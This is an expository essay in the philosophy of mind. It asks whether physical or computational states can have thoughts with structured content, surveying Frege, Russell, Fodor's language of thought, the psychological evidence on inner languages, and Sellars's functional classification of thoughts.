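# Can physical or computational states have thoughts with structured content?

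## What it means for a thought to have parts

A person who believes that Ann saw Bill has a thought about Ann, Bill and seeing. Many philosophers hold that these are parts of what the person thinks, much as "Ann", "saw" and "Bill" are parts of the sentence, and they say that such thoughts have *structured content*. The parts affect what else the person can think and infer. Someone who can think that Ann saw Bill can usually also think that Bill saw Ann, and someone who believes that Ann saw Bill can conclude that somebody saw Bill. A physicist could describe all the cells in a brain or circuits in a computer without mentioning Ann. Can physical or computational states alone give such a system thoughts with parts? Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell debated the parts of thoughts around 1900. Philosophers of mind took up the question about physical states mostly in the later twentieth century,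 and researchers now ask it about trained neural networks as well.

### Content and vehicle

Suppose Carl believes that Ann saw Bill, Dora hopes that she did, and Emil doubts it. Philosophers call these three states of mind *propositional attitudes*, and they call what the states have in common a *content* or *proposition*. Here the content is that Ann saw Bill, and Carl's belief is true if she did and false if she didn't. Jeffrey King, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997), gives the usual reason for distinguishing contents from sentences. A German speaker and an English speaker can both believe that the earth is round, though they would express the belief in different sentences, so what they both believe is neither sentence.

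In *Is Intentionality a Relation?*, Bourget and Mendelovici (2023) define a content as whatever a mental state represents. They point out that this definition leaves open whether contents are ordinary objects, abstract entities or features of the mind itself.

The *vehicle* of a content is the physical or computational state that carries it. When somebody writes "Ann saw Bill", the vehicle is ink. When Carl believes it, the vehicle is some state of his brain, if physicalists are right. The parts of a vehicle need not match the parts of its content. If two friends agree that a lamp in the window means that Ann saw Bill, Ann is part of the content, but no part of the lamp stands for her. The letter "n" is part of the written sentence and stands for nothing. King's entry gives a subtler example from the philosopher Mark Crimmins, in which a speaker who says "It's raining" means that it is raining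 in a particular place, though no word in the sentence stands for the place. A *constituent* is a part of a content or vehicle that can recur in other contents or vehicles, as Ann does in the contents of "Ann saw Bill" and "Ann left".

The lamp means something only because the friends agreed that it would. Philosophers call aboutness *intentionality*, and Bourget and Mendelovici call the lamp's kind *derived*. They call intentionality *original* if it doesn't depend on any other intentionality. A physicalist cannot say that every brain state has only derived intentionality. If Carl's brain state were about Ann only because an observer read it that way, the observer's own thought about Ann would need an explanation too.

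### Six laws of constituency

The six "laws of constituency" describe how the parts of thoughts behave. Neither the name nor the list, which draws on several authors, is standard.

The law of *composition* is that the content of a whole depends on its parts and their arrangement. Replacing Bill with Emil in "Ann saw Bill" changes the content in a way that anyone who understands the parts can predict. Linguists usually state the principle for language, as the claim that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine its meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), the principle could also hold for thought, even if thought is not a language, as long as simpler representations and their structure determine what the complex ones represent. Composition alone does not settle whether Ann contributes the same thing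 to every thought in which she occurs.

Scott Soames and Nathan Salmon, whose work King surveys, have a notation that makes this exact. In their style the content of "Ann saw Bill" is

⟨⟨Ann, Bill⟩, seeing⟩

and it is true in a given circumstance just when the pair ⟨Ann, Bill⟩ is among the pairs whose first member saw the second. The notation also captures *order*. The pair ⟨Bill, Ann⟩ is a different pair, so "Bill saw Ann" has a different content although its constituents are the same. Order in this sense is a matter of who fills which role, and it can survive a change of word order, as it does in "Bill was seen by Ann". Bealer, in *Toward a New Theory of Content*, includes an operation for such cases, which takes a relation to its converse: from seeing, it yields being seen by.

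*Recombination* is the principle that the parts of one thought are available for others. Its best-known formulation is the Generality Constraint, which the British philosopher Gareth Evans proposed in 1982. Clapp and Duhau's *Varieties of the generality constraint* examines his wording closely. Evans held that if a person can think that *a* is F, they must have the conceptual resources to think that *a* is G, for every property G they have a conception of. He pictured the thought that *a* is F as the point where the series "*a* is F, *b* is F, *c* is F" crosses the series "*a* is F, *a* is G, *a* is H". "Ann saw Bill" has three parts that can vary, so by the same reasoning it lies where three series cross. One changes who saw, another changes who was seen, and the third replaces seeing with hearing or helping. Jerry Fodor called much the same fact *systematicity* and made it the basis of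 an argument for symbols in the brain.

How much the constraint requires is open to dispute. Clapp and Duhau show that its force depends on three choices: what counts as being able to have a thought, what counts as having it in mind (grasping what would make it true, or only recognising that it could be true or false), and how many of the possible substitutions a thinker must manage. Ordinary people would probably fail the test if all three were strict, and almost nothing would follow from passing it if all three were lax. Evans himself limited the constraint to predicates that suit their subjects, so that a person who can think that two is prime need not be able to think that Caesar is prime. He also conceded that the constraint may be "an ideal" to which human thinking only approximately conforms. *The Generality of Particular Thought* contains objections to two arguments for the strong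 version and a new argument for a weaker one. The safest reading of the law is therefore the modest one that whoever can think that Ann saw Bill can also think a wide range of the sensible thoughts formed by replacing parts of that thought with others the thinker already has.

From "Ann saw Bill and Carl left" it follows that Ann saw Bill. The same holds for any "P and Q", whatever P and Q are, which makes this a case of *inference by form*. In Bealer's system a conjunction is the result of applying an operation, conj, to two propositions. Let H be any function that assigns each proposition a truth value in some possible way, with T for truth. Then

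H(conj(x, y)) = T if and only if H(x) = T and H(y) = T.

Whenever a conjunction is true, each half of it is true, whatever the halves are about. This fact about contents has a counterpart in thinkers. People who believe a conjunction are generally ready to believe each half, on new subjects as much as on familiar ones. They make mistakes, but the regularity holds across so many subjects that it calls for an explanation in terms of form.

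The law of *unity* is that a thought is more than a list of its parts. Russell (1903), in *The Principles of Mathematics*, observed that the constituents of the proposition that A differs from B seem to be only A, difference and B, yet listing these does not give back the proposition. He argued that even if we add that A is the thing that differs and B the thing it differs from, the result is "still merely a list of terms, not a proposition". He distinguished a relation that actually relates things from the same relation as one more item on the list, but admitted that he could not explain the distinction clearly. For example, an index could list Ann, seeing and Bill as topics, but that list could not be true or false, as the thought that Ann saw Bill can.

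Frege answered that at least one part of any thought must be incomplete, or "unsaturated". The part for "saw" has two gaps, which the parts for Ann and Bill fill. Russell at times suggested instead that the relation holds the proposition together by actually relating its terms. King explains why this cannot be right as it stands. If the content of "Ann saw Bill" consisted of Ann's actually standing in the seeing relation to Bill, the content would exist only if she had seen him, and there would be no false thoughts. Unity also affects how parts can be recombined, because a part cannot be replaced by just any other part. According to a later passage of *The Principles of Mathematics*, anything may take Caesar's place in "the death of Caesar", but a proper name cannot replace "death", and hardly anything can replace "of".

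Several recent philosophers explain the unity of a proposition by what thinkers do. On Soames's later view, a thinker *predicates* redness of a ball, for example by seeing it as red, and the proposition that the ball is red is the type of act that all such thinkers perform. Trenton Merricks, by contrast, holds that propositions have no constituents and represent the world by nature, and that nothing explains why they do. A physicalist who agrees with Soames that acts of predicating hold contents together must explain in physical terms what predicating is, without appealing to the content of the act.

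The last law, *embedding*, is that one thought can be part of another. The thought that Ann saw Bill is part of the thought that she did not see him, the thought that if Ann saw Bill she will tell Carl, and the thought that Dora believes that Ann saw Bill. Someone can accept the conditional without believing that Ann saw Bill, but the content must be the same on its own as it is inside the conditional. Otherwise, a person who later learned that Ann had seen Bill could not conclude that she would tell Carl. Peter Hanks, who builds commitment into the act of predicating, must say that words like "if" and "or" cancel the commitment but leave the truth conditions intact, and King thinks it is very hard to maintain both claims. In Bealer's system, propositions belong to the same domain as people and properties, so a thinker can have a belief about a proposition as easily as about Ann, and nothing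 prevents a further belief about that belief. Embedding also causes trouble for philosophers who treat contents as sets of possible worlds, without parts, because they must count any two contents that are true in exactly the same circumstances as one object of belief.

### Physicalism, functionalism and computation

Physicalism is the view that mental facts either are physical facts or are determined by them. On the second, weaker claim, two physically identical worlds could not differ in what anyone in them thought. *What Psychological States are Not* (Block and Fodor 1972) distinguishes two ways of identifying the mental with the physical. Type physicalists hold that each kind of mental state is one kind of physical state, so everyone who believes that Ann saw Bill is in the same kind of brain state. Token physicalists hold only that each particular belief is some physical state or other.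 Block and Fodor use "physicalism" only for the type version, which they reject, but their arguments do not rule out token physicalism.

Those arguments depend on *multiple realisability*, the possibility that different kinds of physical state could be the same kind of mental state. Block and Fodor offer three grounds for it. First, different parts of a brain can serve the same psychological function. For instance, early injury can lead to language developing in the right hemisphere of a right-handed person. Second, species with very different bodies may have developed similar psychologies under similar pressures, as they have developed similar behaviour. Third, if machines could have psychological states at all, an engineer could probably build one that resembled an organism psychologically but differed from it physically. Block and Fodor claim only that these grounds are empirically likely,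 not that they are proved.

Functionalism is the view that what makes something a particular mental state is its causal role, whatever it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives an example it calls simplistic, in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce, among other things, anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, and wincing or moaning. A state's causal role includes its relations to other mental states. For example, a belief that it will rain leads a person to take an umbrella only if that person also wants to stay dry. Behaviourists, by contrast, tried to define mental states by behaviour alone. Functionalism does not entail physicalism, since a non-physical soul could in principle have states with the right causes and effects, but most materialists who are functionalists think that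 only physical states actually play these roles.

Computational functionalism adds that the relevant roles are computational. Hilary Putnam's early version, from the 1960s, described a mind by a machine table, a list of instructions such as "if the machine is in state Sᵢ and receives input Iⱼ, it goes into state Sₖ and produces output Oₗ". The same table can run on different hardware, so the view allows for multiple realisability. It has more trouble with the laws of constituency, because each state in the table is a state of the whole machine. If S₁₇ is believing that Ann saw Bill and S₂₃ is believing that Bill saw Ann, the table doesn't show that the two have parts in common. Later versions describe roles in more detail, but the view remains contested in all its forms, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) notes in its study of consciousness in AI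 systems.

The question about structured content concerns thoughts, which are states whose contents can be true or false. Whether a system with such states is also conscious is a separate question. But the speakers in Bourget and Mendelovici's dialogue are inclined to identify original intentionality with consciousness, and anyone who does so will doubt that a system can have such states without being conscious.

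### Three demands on a physicalist account

A physicalist account of structured content should show how physical states can realise such content (*realisation*), explain why thinkers obey the laws of constituency (*explanation*), and settle which constituents a given thought has (*determination*). An account that does one of these may not do the others.

A machine could answer questions about who saw whom among a hundred people by using a lookup table. There are 100 × 99 = 9,900 sentences that report one of them seeing another, and an engineer could type in a separate reply to every question about each sentence. Asked whether anybody saw Bill if Ann saw Bill, the machine would print "yes". Its replies would fit order, recombination and inference by form, and a philosopher who thought that correct replies suffice for having thoughts would have to grant realisation. Explanation would still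 be missing, because each entry in the table is independent of the rest. If every entry about Bill seeing Ann were deleted, those about Ann seeing Bill would work as before. The machine can answer questions about both only because the engineer entered replies for both. Block and Fodor draw a related conclusion. They argue that for any organism whose inputs and outputs a computer could list, some Turing machine (an idealised computer) has the same inputs and outputs, but it does not follow that the organism has a best description on which its machine states correspond to its psychological states.

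A second machine stores records with three slots, such as α σ β, and its rules exchange the marks or copy them into new records. It can form β σ α from the same marks, and when two records are joined by a mark for "and", it can detach either one. Here the structure of the vehicle does explain why the machine's abilities come in families, but it does not settle what the marks stand for. Suppose α stands for Ann and β for Bill. On one reading, σ stands for seeing, and α σ β means that Ann sees Bill. On another, σ stands for being seen by, and the slots are read in reverse order, so the same record means that Bill is seen by Ann. Every complete record has the same truth conditions on both readings, although one constituent, the relation σ stands for, differs.

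The arrangement of the marks does not by itself fix the truth conditions either. King imagines a community whose language contains the sentence "Dara swims", with the same grammar as in English, but whose speakers take it to be true just when Dara does not swim. They differ from English speakers in how they interpret the joining of the two words. People can also disagree about where one part ends and another begins. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Compositionality*, composition does not determine what the parts are, and "sleeps" may count as a single unit or as "sleep" plus the present tense. Similarly, "saw" might contribute one constituent to Carl's belief or two, seeing and pastness.

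Frege and Russell disagreed about what sort of thing a constituent is. Russell thought that Mont Blanc itself is part of the proposition that Mont Blanc is more than 4,000 metres high. Frege thought the constituent was a *sense*, roughly a way of picking the mountain out. He had good reason to think so, because "Cicero is Cicero" is trivial and "Cicero is Tully" can be informative, although both names refer to the same Roman orator. If Frege is right, tracing Carl's brain state back to Ann does not determine which constituent his belief contains, because he might know her under two names without realising that they refer to the same woman.

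A physicalist could try to resist this demand by denying that there is always a fact about which constituents a thought has. But the physicalist would then have to restate recombination and composition without referring to constituents.

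## Fodor's proposal: sentences in the brain

### Field's problem

If believing is a relation between a person and a proposition, physicalists must explain how a physical thing can stand in that relation. Hartry Field posed this problem in "Mental Representation" (1978) and named it after Franz Brentano, who held that nothing physical is directed at an object in the way that mental states are. Ordinary physical relations hold only between things that exist. Aydede quotes Roderick Chisholm's example in *Language of Thought Hypothesis* that Diogenes could not have sat in his tub unless there was a tub, but he could have looked for an honest man even if there were none. Similarly, Carl can believe that Ann saw Bill even if she didn't. Propositions are also abstract on most accounts, so it is hard to see how one could affect Carl's brain.

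Field put an inner sentence between the person and the proposition. On his account, Carl believes that Ann saw Bill if and only if there is a sentence S in his brain such that

1. Carl stands in a certain functional relation to S, and
2. S means that Ann saw Bill.

Philosophers often describe the functional relation by saying that S is in Carl's "belief box". The box is a metaphor for a causal role. Perception tends to add sentences to it, inference makes new sentences out of those already there, and these sentences combine with desires to produce action. If Carl only hoped that Ann saw Bill, S would play a different role but mean the same thing.

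The meaning of S comes from its parts, much as in Alfred Tarski's definition of truth for formal languages. Suppose S is α σ β, where α refers to Ann, β refers to Bill and σ stands for seeing. Then S is true just when Ann saw Bill, and it has this truth condition even if she didn't, so false beliefs need no special treatment. A system with symbols for 100 people and 20 relations can form 100 × 99 × 20 = 198,000 sentences relating one of those people to another. A physicalist who could explain what the 120 symbols refer to, and what it means to put them in that order, would have explained the truth conditions of all 198,000. Field hoped that a causal theory would explain what the simple symbols refer to. According to Aydede, Field's main argument for inner sentences was that, given such a theory, no other naturalistic account had a chance of solving Brentano's problem.

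### Thinking by shape

Jerry Fodor, another American philosopher, developed the best-known version of this idea in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and *Psychosemantics* (1987). He held that the inner sentences belong to a language of thought, or "Mentalese", with its own grammar, and that mental processes depend only on the form of these sentences. In 1975 he argued that the best psychological theories of perception, concept learning and decision-making treated all three as computation, and that computation needs representations to work on.

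Fodor thought that Mentalese could not be a natural language such as English, because children can learn their first language only if they can already form hypotheses about what its words mean. Critics replied that if people understand English by translating it into Mentalese, they seem to need a further language in which to understand Mentalese. Fodor answered that Mentalese is innate, so nobody has to learn it, and that the brain operates on its sentences without having to interpret them as a listener interprets English. Those sentences must therefore get their meaning from something other than a further language, perhaps from their causal relations to the world. In the terms of the previous section, Mentalese must have original intentionality.

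Fodor compared the form of a symbol to the geometry of a key, which determines which locks the key will open. For example, suppose that a machine's belief box contains the record

K[α σ β][γ λ]

and that the machine has a rule for any record consisting of K and two bracketed strings: write whatever is in the first pair of brackets as a new record. The machine applies the rule in three steps.

1. It compares the first mark of the record with the shape K and finds a match.
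2. It locates the first opening bracket and the bracket that closes it.
3. It copies the marks between them in order, which adds the record α σ β to the belief box.

The machine has used only the shapes and positions of marks. Now let α σ β mean that Ann saw Bill, γ λ mean that Carl left, and K mean "and". A K-record is then true exactly when both its halves are true.

| α σ β | γ λ | K[α σ β][γ λ] |
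|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | false |
| false | false | false |

The K-record is true only in the top row, where α σ β is also true, so the rule never leads from a true record to a false one. The same table applies to any other pair of records, so a machine that can draw this inference about Ann can draw it about anything it has symbols for. People who can draw one inference likewise seem able to draw others of similar form. Aydede observes that we don't find people who can infer A from "A and B" but cannot infer C from "A and B and C".

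Kurt Gödel proved in 1930 that formal rules can capture every valid argument in first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some". Alan Turing showed that a physical machine could follow such rules. At least for deduction, these results together answer Descartes, who thought that no merely material thing could be rational. But much human reasoning is not deductive. Fodor himself came to doubt that computation could account for how people find the best explanation of their evidence, since almost anything a person believes might be relevant.

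The proposal meets the demand for explanation well, because reusable symbols account for order and recombination. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn later used this point to argue against neural networks as models of thought. The proposal handles embedding just as easily, because α σ β is the same string inside a K-record as it is alone. It has more difficulty with unity, because the grammar specifies which rows of marks the machine should treat as sentences but, as in the "Dara swims" example, doesn't determine what their arrangement means.

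### How a symbol could refer to horses

Form does not determine reference, as the two readings of σ in the previous section illustrate. Fodor made this point in 1978, when he observed that a program simulating the Six Day War and a program simulating a chess game could be indistinguishable once translated into machine code.

The form of the rules does constrain how K can be interpreted. If K meant "or", the copying rule could produce a false record from a true one, as it would if Carl had left but Ann had not seen Bill. Suppose the machine also has a rule that copies the second half of a K-record, and another that joins any two records with K. If all three rules preserve truth, a K-record must be true exactly when both halves are. But no such rules determine that a symbol refers to Ann or to seeing. Some philosophers hope that a symbol's whole role in inference will determine its meaning,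 but Fodor and Ernest Lepore rejected this view.

Fodor instead tried to explain what a symbol means by what causes it. On the simplest causal theory, the inner symbol HORSE means *horse* because horses cause it to occur. But suppose Carl sees a cow on a dark night and takes it for a horse. The cow has also caused HORSE, so the theory seems to imply that HORSE means *horse or cow on a dark night*, and that Carl has therefore made no mistake. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*.

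Fodor's solution was that the two causal connections are not on a par. Cows cause HORSE only because horses do. If horses lost their power to cause HORSE, cows would lose theirs too, but if cows stopped causing HORSE, perhaps because the light improved, horses would still cause it. On this theory of *asymmetric dependence*, HORSE means *horse* if

- it is a law that horses cause HORSE,
- whenever anything else causes HORSE, its power to do so depends on the law about horses, and
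- the law about horses does not depend on the power of those other things.

The definition mentions only causes, laws and dependence, so it doesn't presuppose meaning, and it leaves room for error. But whether the dependence holds seems to vary with how the connection between horses and HORSE breaks. Suppose horses stopped causing HORSE because they had come to look like camels. A cow on a dark night would still look the way horses used to, and Carl might still take it for a horse. Fodor would say that this is the wrong kind of break, because he had in mind cases in which horses no longer cause HORSE because the symbol has come to mean something else. But he cannot use that description to pick out the right cases, because the theory is supposed to explain meaning without assuming it. Fodor replied that the theory requires only that the dependence hold, whatever explains it. This avoids the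 circularity, but it leaves physicalists without a reason to expect the dependence to hold.

Another objection is that HORSE might mean *horsy look* rather than *horse*. Horses cause HORSE partly by looking a certain way, so the connection between horses and HORSE seems to depend on the connection between horsy looks and HORSE. Fodor answered that no particular look is essential. Carl can recognise a horse by its neigh, its hoofprints, a friend's report or any number of other signs, and all these routes have only the horse in common. This is a good reply for an adult with many ways of finding out about horses, but a weaker one for an animal or machine with a single sensor.

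The hardest cases are pairs of candidate meanings that always occur together, such as seeing and being seen by. If one of these relations causes the symbol σ, so does the other, and neither connection depends on the other in the one-sided way that the theory requires, so the theory does not settle which of them σ stands for. W. V. Quine had raised a similar problem about translation, and Fodor tried to answer it separately. In the online discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan argues that no naturalistic account on offer is enough to pick out the fine-grained, determinate content that philosophers usually assume mental representations have. If she is right, the language of thought does not meet the demand for determination, even if it explains how thinkers reason.

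### Laws about content and mechanisms that respond to form

Ordinary psychological explanations mention what people believe and want. For example, people who want something and believe that a certain action will get it tend to take that action, other things being equal. Fodor thought that psychology contains real laws of this kind, which he called *intentional* because they mention content, and that computational mechanisms implement them. In Carl's case, a sentence in the desire box matches part of a sentence in the belief box, and the match starts a process that ends in action. Fodor thought this arrangement was normal in science, where the laws of one field usually depend on mechanisms described in another vocabulary.

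The proposal also helps with a puzzle of Donald Davidson's, which Aydede discusses. A climber wants to rid himself of the weight of a man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement they would have justified, but he did not let go on purpose. A defender of Mentalese can say that the form of the inner sentences guides the process from belief and desire to movement in a deliberate action, but did not in the climber's case.

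But computation responds to a symbol's form, while what the symbol refers to depends on connections with the outside world, and nothing in the machinery guarantees that form and reference will correspond. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. An inhabitant's inner symbols could have the same form as an earthling's but refer to a different liquid. Symbols of different forms can also refer to the same thing. Suppose Carl knows Ann both as his neighbour and as "Dr Reed", without realising that they are the same woman. He wants to speak to Dr Reed and believes that his neighbour is beside him, yet he says nothing. If we describe his attitudes only by whom they are about, he wants to speak to a woman whom he believes to be beside him, and the intentional law predicts that he will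 speak.

Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, discuss Fodor's response to this worry in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994). Fodor wanted to combine the computational model with the view that content consists only of causal or lawlike relations between brain states and the world. He argued that form and reference need only match reliably. Nobody on Earth meets Putnam's other liquid, and people usually find out about identities that matter to their plans, so the intentional laws hold with some exceptions. In *LOT 2* (2008) he again treated reference as the content of a symbol and explained cases like Carl's by the difference between two symbols. On this view, such cases involve one constituent with two vehicles, rather than two constituents as Frege thought.

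This position is consistent, but it gives content an odd place in the explanation of behaviour. The philosopher Stephen Stich asked why psychologists should state their laws in terms of content if the mechanisms respond only to form. Fodor can reply that intentional laws apply to people, and perhaps to other creatures, whose mechanisms differ. That is a good reason to keep the laws, but it doesn't show that what a symbol refers to affects any particular step in Carl's reasoning.

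### The chess program's queen

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a different objection in his review of *The Language of Thought*. He reported that a chess program's designer had said of a rival program, "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could act on it by chasing the queen around the board. Yet none of the rival program's records meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The tendency emerged from many other operations. Dennett saw no reason to expect a closer match between people's beliefs and the sentences in their heads.

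Fodor replied that an account of belief can start from core cases, in which having a thought is an event that plays a causal part in someone's reasoning. Only these cases require an inner sentence with the same content. Other beliefs can be derivative. Aydede's example is the belief that lions don't eat with knives and forks, which most people hold although it has never crossed their minds. This belief needs no sentence of its own if it follows in a suitable way from sentences the person does have. Rules don't need sentences either. The machine that copied α σ β worked by the rule "from a conjunction, infer its first half" without having a record of it. Any computer must have some rules built in, since a written rule does nothing until something applies it.

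Dennett's example does not refute the language of thought, because the program still needed explicit records of the board and the pieces. But the belief about the queen isn't an ordinary derivative belief, because the program was acting on it all along and nobody could deduce it from the records of the board. Fodor must either deny that it is a belief or accept that some beliefs come from the way a system works as a whole. In that case, inner sentences cannot determine which constituents those beliefs have. The program's tendency would be the same whether we described its belief as about queens, strong pieces or early attacks. The proposal explains less of human thought the more such beliefs people have.

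### Evidence from psychology

How much of the mind uses an inner language is partly an empirical question. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, argue that many mental systems use one, though not all. They concentrate on vision, infants, animals and fast automatic reasoning, where an inner language might seem least likely, and look for six properties of such a language.

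| Property | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | One part can disappear while the rest remains, as when someone deletes "square" from "pink square object" |
| Role-filler independence | A role stays the same whatever fills it, and a filler stays the same in any role |
| Predicate–argument structure | The vehicle itself applies a predicate to something, with a result that can be true or false |
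| Logical operators | There are symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if" |
| Inferential promiscuity | The representations are available for inference automatically and without natural language |
| Abstract content | A symbol can stand for bottles without specifying a colour or shape |

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that the six properties tend to occur together, which would be surprising unless inner languages were common. They do not treat any single property as decisive, and they allow that an inner language might lack several.

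In vision, their main example is the *object file*, a representation that tracks an object as it moves and stores some of its features. People can lose track of an object's colour without losing track of the object. They also sometimes attribute one object's feature to another, as if writing the right predicate next to the wrong name. In one kind of experiment, a picture of an apple appears on a moving object, and people then respond faster to the word "apple" if it appears on the same object. There is no such benefit for words that are merely associated, like "bread" and "butter", which suggests that the file contains a category and not just an image or an association.

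Experiments on relations come closer to the structure of "Ann saw Bill". People searching for a picture of a phone in a cup are more likely to respond by mistake to an egg in a pan than to a book on a table. The visual system seems to represent containment separately from the objects that fill its two roles. This is good evidence that it can represent the same relation with different objects, though confusing similar-looking scenes does not show that the representation has the grammar of a sentence.

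Some of the evidence on inference comes from a task in which an experimenter hides a reward in one of two cups and shows that one of them is empty. A child who picks the other might be reasoning "A or B, not A, therefore B". But the child might also start with two unconnected thoughts, "maybe A" and "maybe B", and drop the first. Mody and Carey therefore used two pairs of cups, with one reward in each pair. When one cup turns out to be empty, only its partner is certain to contain a reward, and a child with only "maybe" thoughts would have no reason to prefer it to the other two. Children of two and a half, who can do the two-cup task, failed this one, while three- and five-year-olds succeeded. A grey parrot called Griffin chose correctly on nearly every trial of a modified version, where chance was 33%.

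Quilty-Dunn and colleagues suggest that the younger children failed because the task overloaded their memory. In a simpler experiment, twelve-month-olds saw someone put one of two hidden objects into a cup, but couldn't see which. When one object then appeared outside the cup, they looked longer if the cup turned out not to contain the other. Their pupils widened and their eyes moved as adults' did during the same inference. Carey, whose own experiments are central to this research, is sceptical of such interpretations. She and Brian Leahy suggest that children may instead simulate one possibility after another. Infants and adults probably do something similar, since their eyes move in similar ways, but adults may be simulating too.

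Quilty-Dunn and colleagues cite experiments on automatic reasoning in which people judge only whether a conclusion is believable. People are slower to reject "Penguins fly" when it follows from "All birds fly" and "Penguins are birds" than when it doesn't follow from anything they have read. The form of the argument affects them although they have no reason to attend to it. In another study, participants read that a character called Ibbonif was trustworthy if they saw a green circle and malicious if they saw a purple pentagon. A system that only associated words would have linked Ibbonif equally with trustworthiness and malice, but participants' quick, indirect responses depended on which shape they saw.

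The review also compares computer models of how people learn invented concepts, such as "wudsy", meaning the tallest object that is either blue or green. Models with a full set of logical operators fitted people's answers better than models that stored only features or similar examples, and models with quantifiers such as "all" and "some" did better still. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues acknowledge that a good fit is only defeasible evidence that the brain works as the model does. They also allow that a neural network might implement an inner language. Their comparisons with networks date from 2022 or earlier.

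Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, replies that human cognition matches the hypothesis poorly on three of the six properties: discrete constituents, role-filler independence and logical operators. He thinks the hypothesis is a better description of how human thought ought to work than of how it does work. In another reply, Iris Oved, Joshua Hartshorne and colleagues agree that language-like representations belong in the best account of the mind, but doubt that anyone can understand them independently of neural networks. Lupyan's objection is more serious for Fodor, who needs inner symbols that keep exactly the same identity from one thought to the next. If they do so only approximately, the rule that copies α σ β from a K-record describes only roughly what the brain does, and some other mechanism must explain why people reason by form.

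## Sellars's proposal: thoughts classified by their role

### The myth of Jones

Fodor explained the meaning of public speech by the meaning of inner symbols. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars had already tried the reverse in "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956). He imagined a community whose members talk about public objects, draw inferences and discuss what their words mean, but have no concept of an inner thought. If Carl says aloud that Ann saw Bill and then goes to ask her about it, his neighbours can explain what he does by what he said, but they can't explain it that way if he goes without having said anything.

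Jones, a member of the community, then proposes that something happens inside Carl that resembles saying "Ann saw Bill", and that it guides what Carl does even when he is silent. When Carl does speak, his speech is the last stage of the same process. Sellars compared Jones to physicists who modelled gas molecules on bouncing balls without supposing that molecules have colours. Jones likewise doesn't suppose that Carl has a hidden tongue or makes inner sounds. He does suppose that these inner episodes, like spoken sentences, can be about Ann, be true or false, and follow from one another. He leaves it to later science to discover what the episodes are made of, and they may turn out to be events in the brain. Jones then teaches his neighbours to report their own thoughts without first observing their own behaviour, much as they can report what they see.

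Sellars meant the story to show that people could get the concept of a thought from the concept of meaningful speech, not to describe how they actually did. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, his theory of thinking was "proto-functionalist", and he believed that thoughts fit into a broadly naturalistic picture of the world. But Jones's theory borrows the notion of meaning from speech, so a physicalist who adopts it must still explain what gives speech its meaning without appealing to thoughts.

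### Dot quotation

In *Meaning as Functional Classification*, Sellars (1974) approached this task through a deliberately simplified theory he called Verbal Behaviorism. In this theory, thinking that Ann saw Bill is saying so candidly, as people do when they think out loud, or being about to say so. Sellars used the theory to study meaning without relying on inner episodes, though he didn't believe it covered all there is to thinking.

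His main example is the sentence "'Und' in German means *and*", which seems to report a relation between a word and some further thing, its meaning. Sellars thought that it classifies the word instead. To express this he used dots as a special kind of quotation mark. An ·and· is any item, in any language, that does the job "and" does in ours. The sentence about German then becomes

"Und"s in German are ·and·s.

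On this analysis, "means" is a special form of "is", and saying what a word means is like saying that a piece in a board game is a queen. Two games may use different materials and movements but have the same rules when stated abstractly enough. Pieces in both games can then be queens, whatever they are made of.

Sellars applies the same analysis to thoughts. If Carl believes that Ann saw Bill, he has a state that is an ·Ann saw Bill·. Its constituents are an ·Ann·, a ·saw· and a ·Bill·, each of which can play the same role in other thoughts. For Sellars, "that Ann saw Bill" classifies Carl's state and does not name an abstract object, so there is no relation between a physical thing and a proposition of the kind Field wanted to explain. He treated "triangularity" in the same way, as a means of talking about whatever expressions play the role of "triangular".

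Three kinds of move give an expression its role:

- *Language entry*: a speaker responds to something in the surroundings, as when someone sees a red object and says "This is red".
- *Moves within language*: a speaker passes from one sentence to another, as in "Lightning, so shortly thunder".
- *Language departure*: a speaker acts on a sentence, as when someone says "I will now raise my hand" and the hand goes up.

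The sentences speakers avoid matter even more than the ones they say. Sellars argued that if Tom were seriously disposed to think aloud "It is raining and it is not raining", we could not describe him as having said that it is not raining, only as having made the noises. Inferring by form is therefore part of what it takes to have thoughts with "and" and "not" in them. This gives a reason why every thinker with such thoughts mostly obeys the law, but it doesn't identify the mechanism by which a brain does so.

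How finely we divide roles depends on why we are classifying. Suppose Germans used "oder" only for "one or the other or both", and English speakers used "or" only for "one or the other but not both". Sellars wrote that we could still count "oder" as an ·or· for some purposes, and call the two words merely similar for others. He would presumably have said the same about whether "saw" contributes one constituent to Carl's belief or two, seeing and pastness. His modest answer to the demand for determination is therefore that thoughts have constituents, but there need not be a single correct way to count them.

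### A language without predicates

In "Naming and Saying" (1962), Sellars described an invented language, Jumblese, which has names but no predicate words. Its users say what a thing is like by writing its name in a certain style. The philosopher James O'Shea gives a version with these conventions:

| Sign | What the writer says |
|---|---|
| **b**, in bold | b is blue |
| *a*, in italics | a is red |
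| A, as a capital | a is triangular |
| *A*, as an italic capital | a is red and triangular |

The last sign is a single letter that expresses two claims about the object it names. No part of it is a word for red, but anyone who knows the conventions can say that another object is also red by writing its name in italics.

Relations can work similarly. Suppose that writing "Ann" directly above "Bill" means that Ann saw Bill, putting "Bill" on top means that Bill saw Ann, and writing the names side by side means that Ann heard Bill. With 100 names and 20 arrangements, users of this language could say the same 198,000 things as users of the 120-symbol system in the previous section, without a symbol for any of the 20 relations. The vehicle obeys order and recombination even though no separate part of it stands for seeing, which is a constituent of the content.

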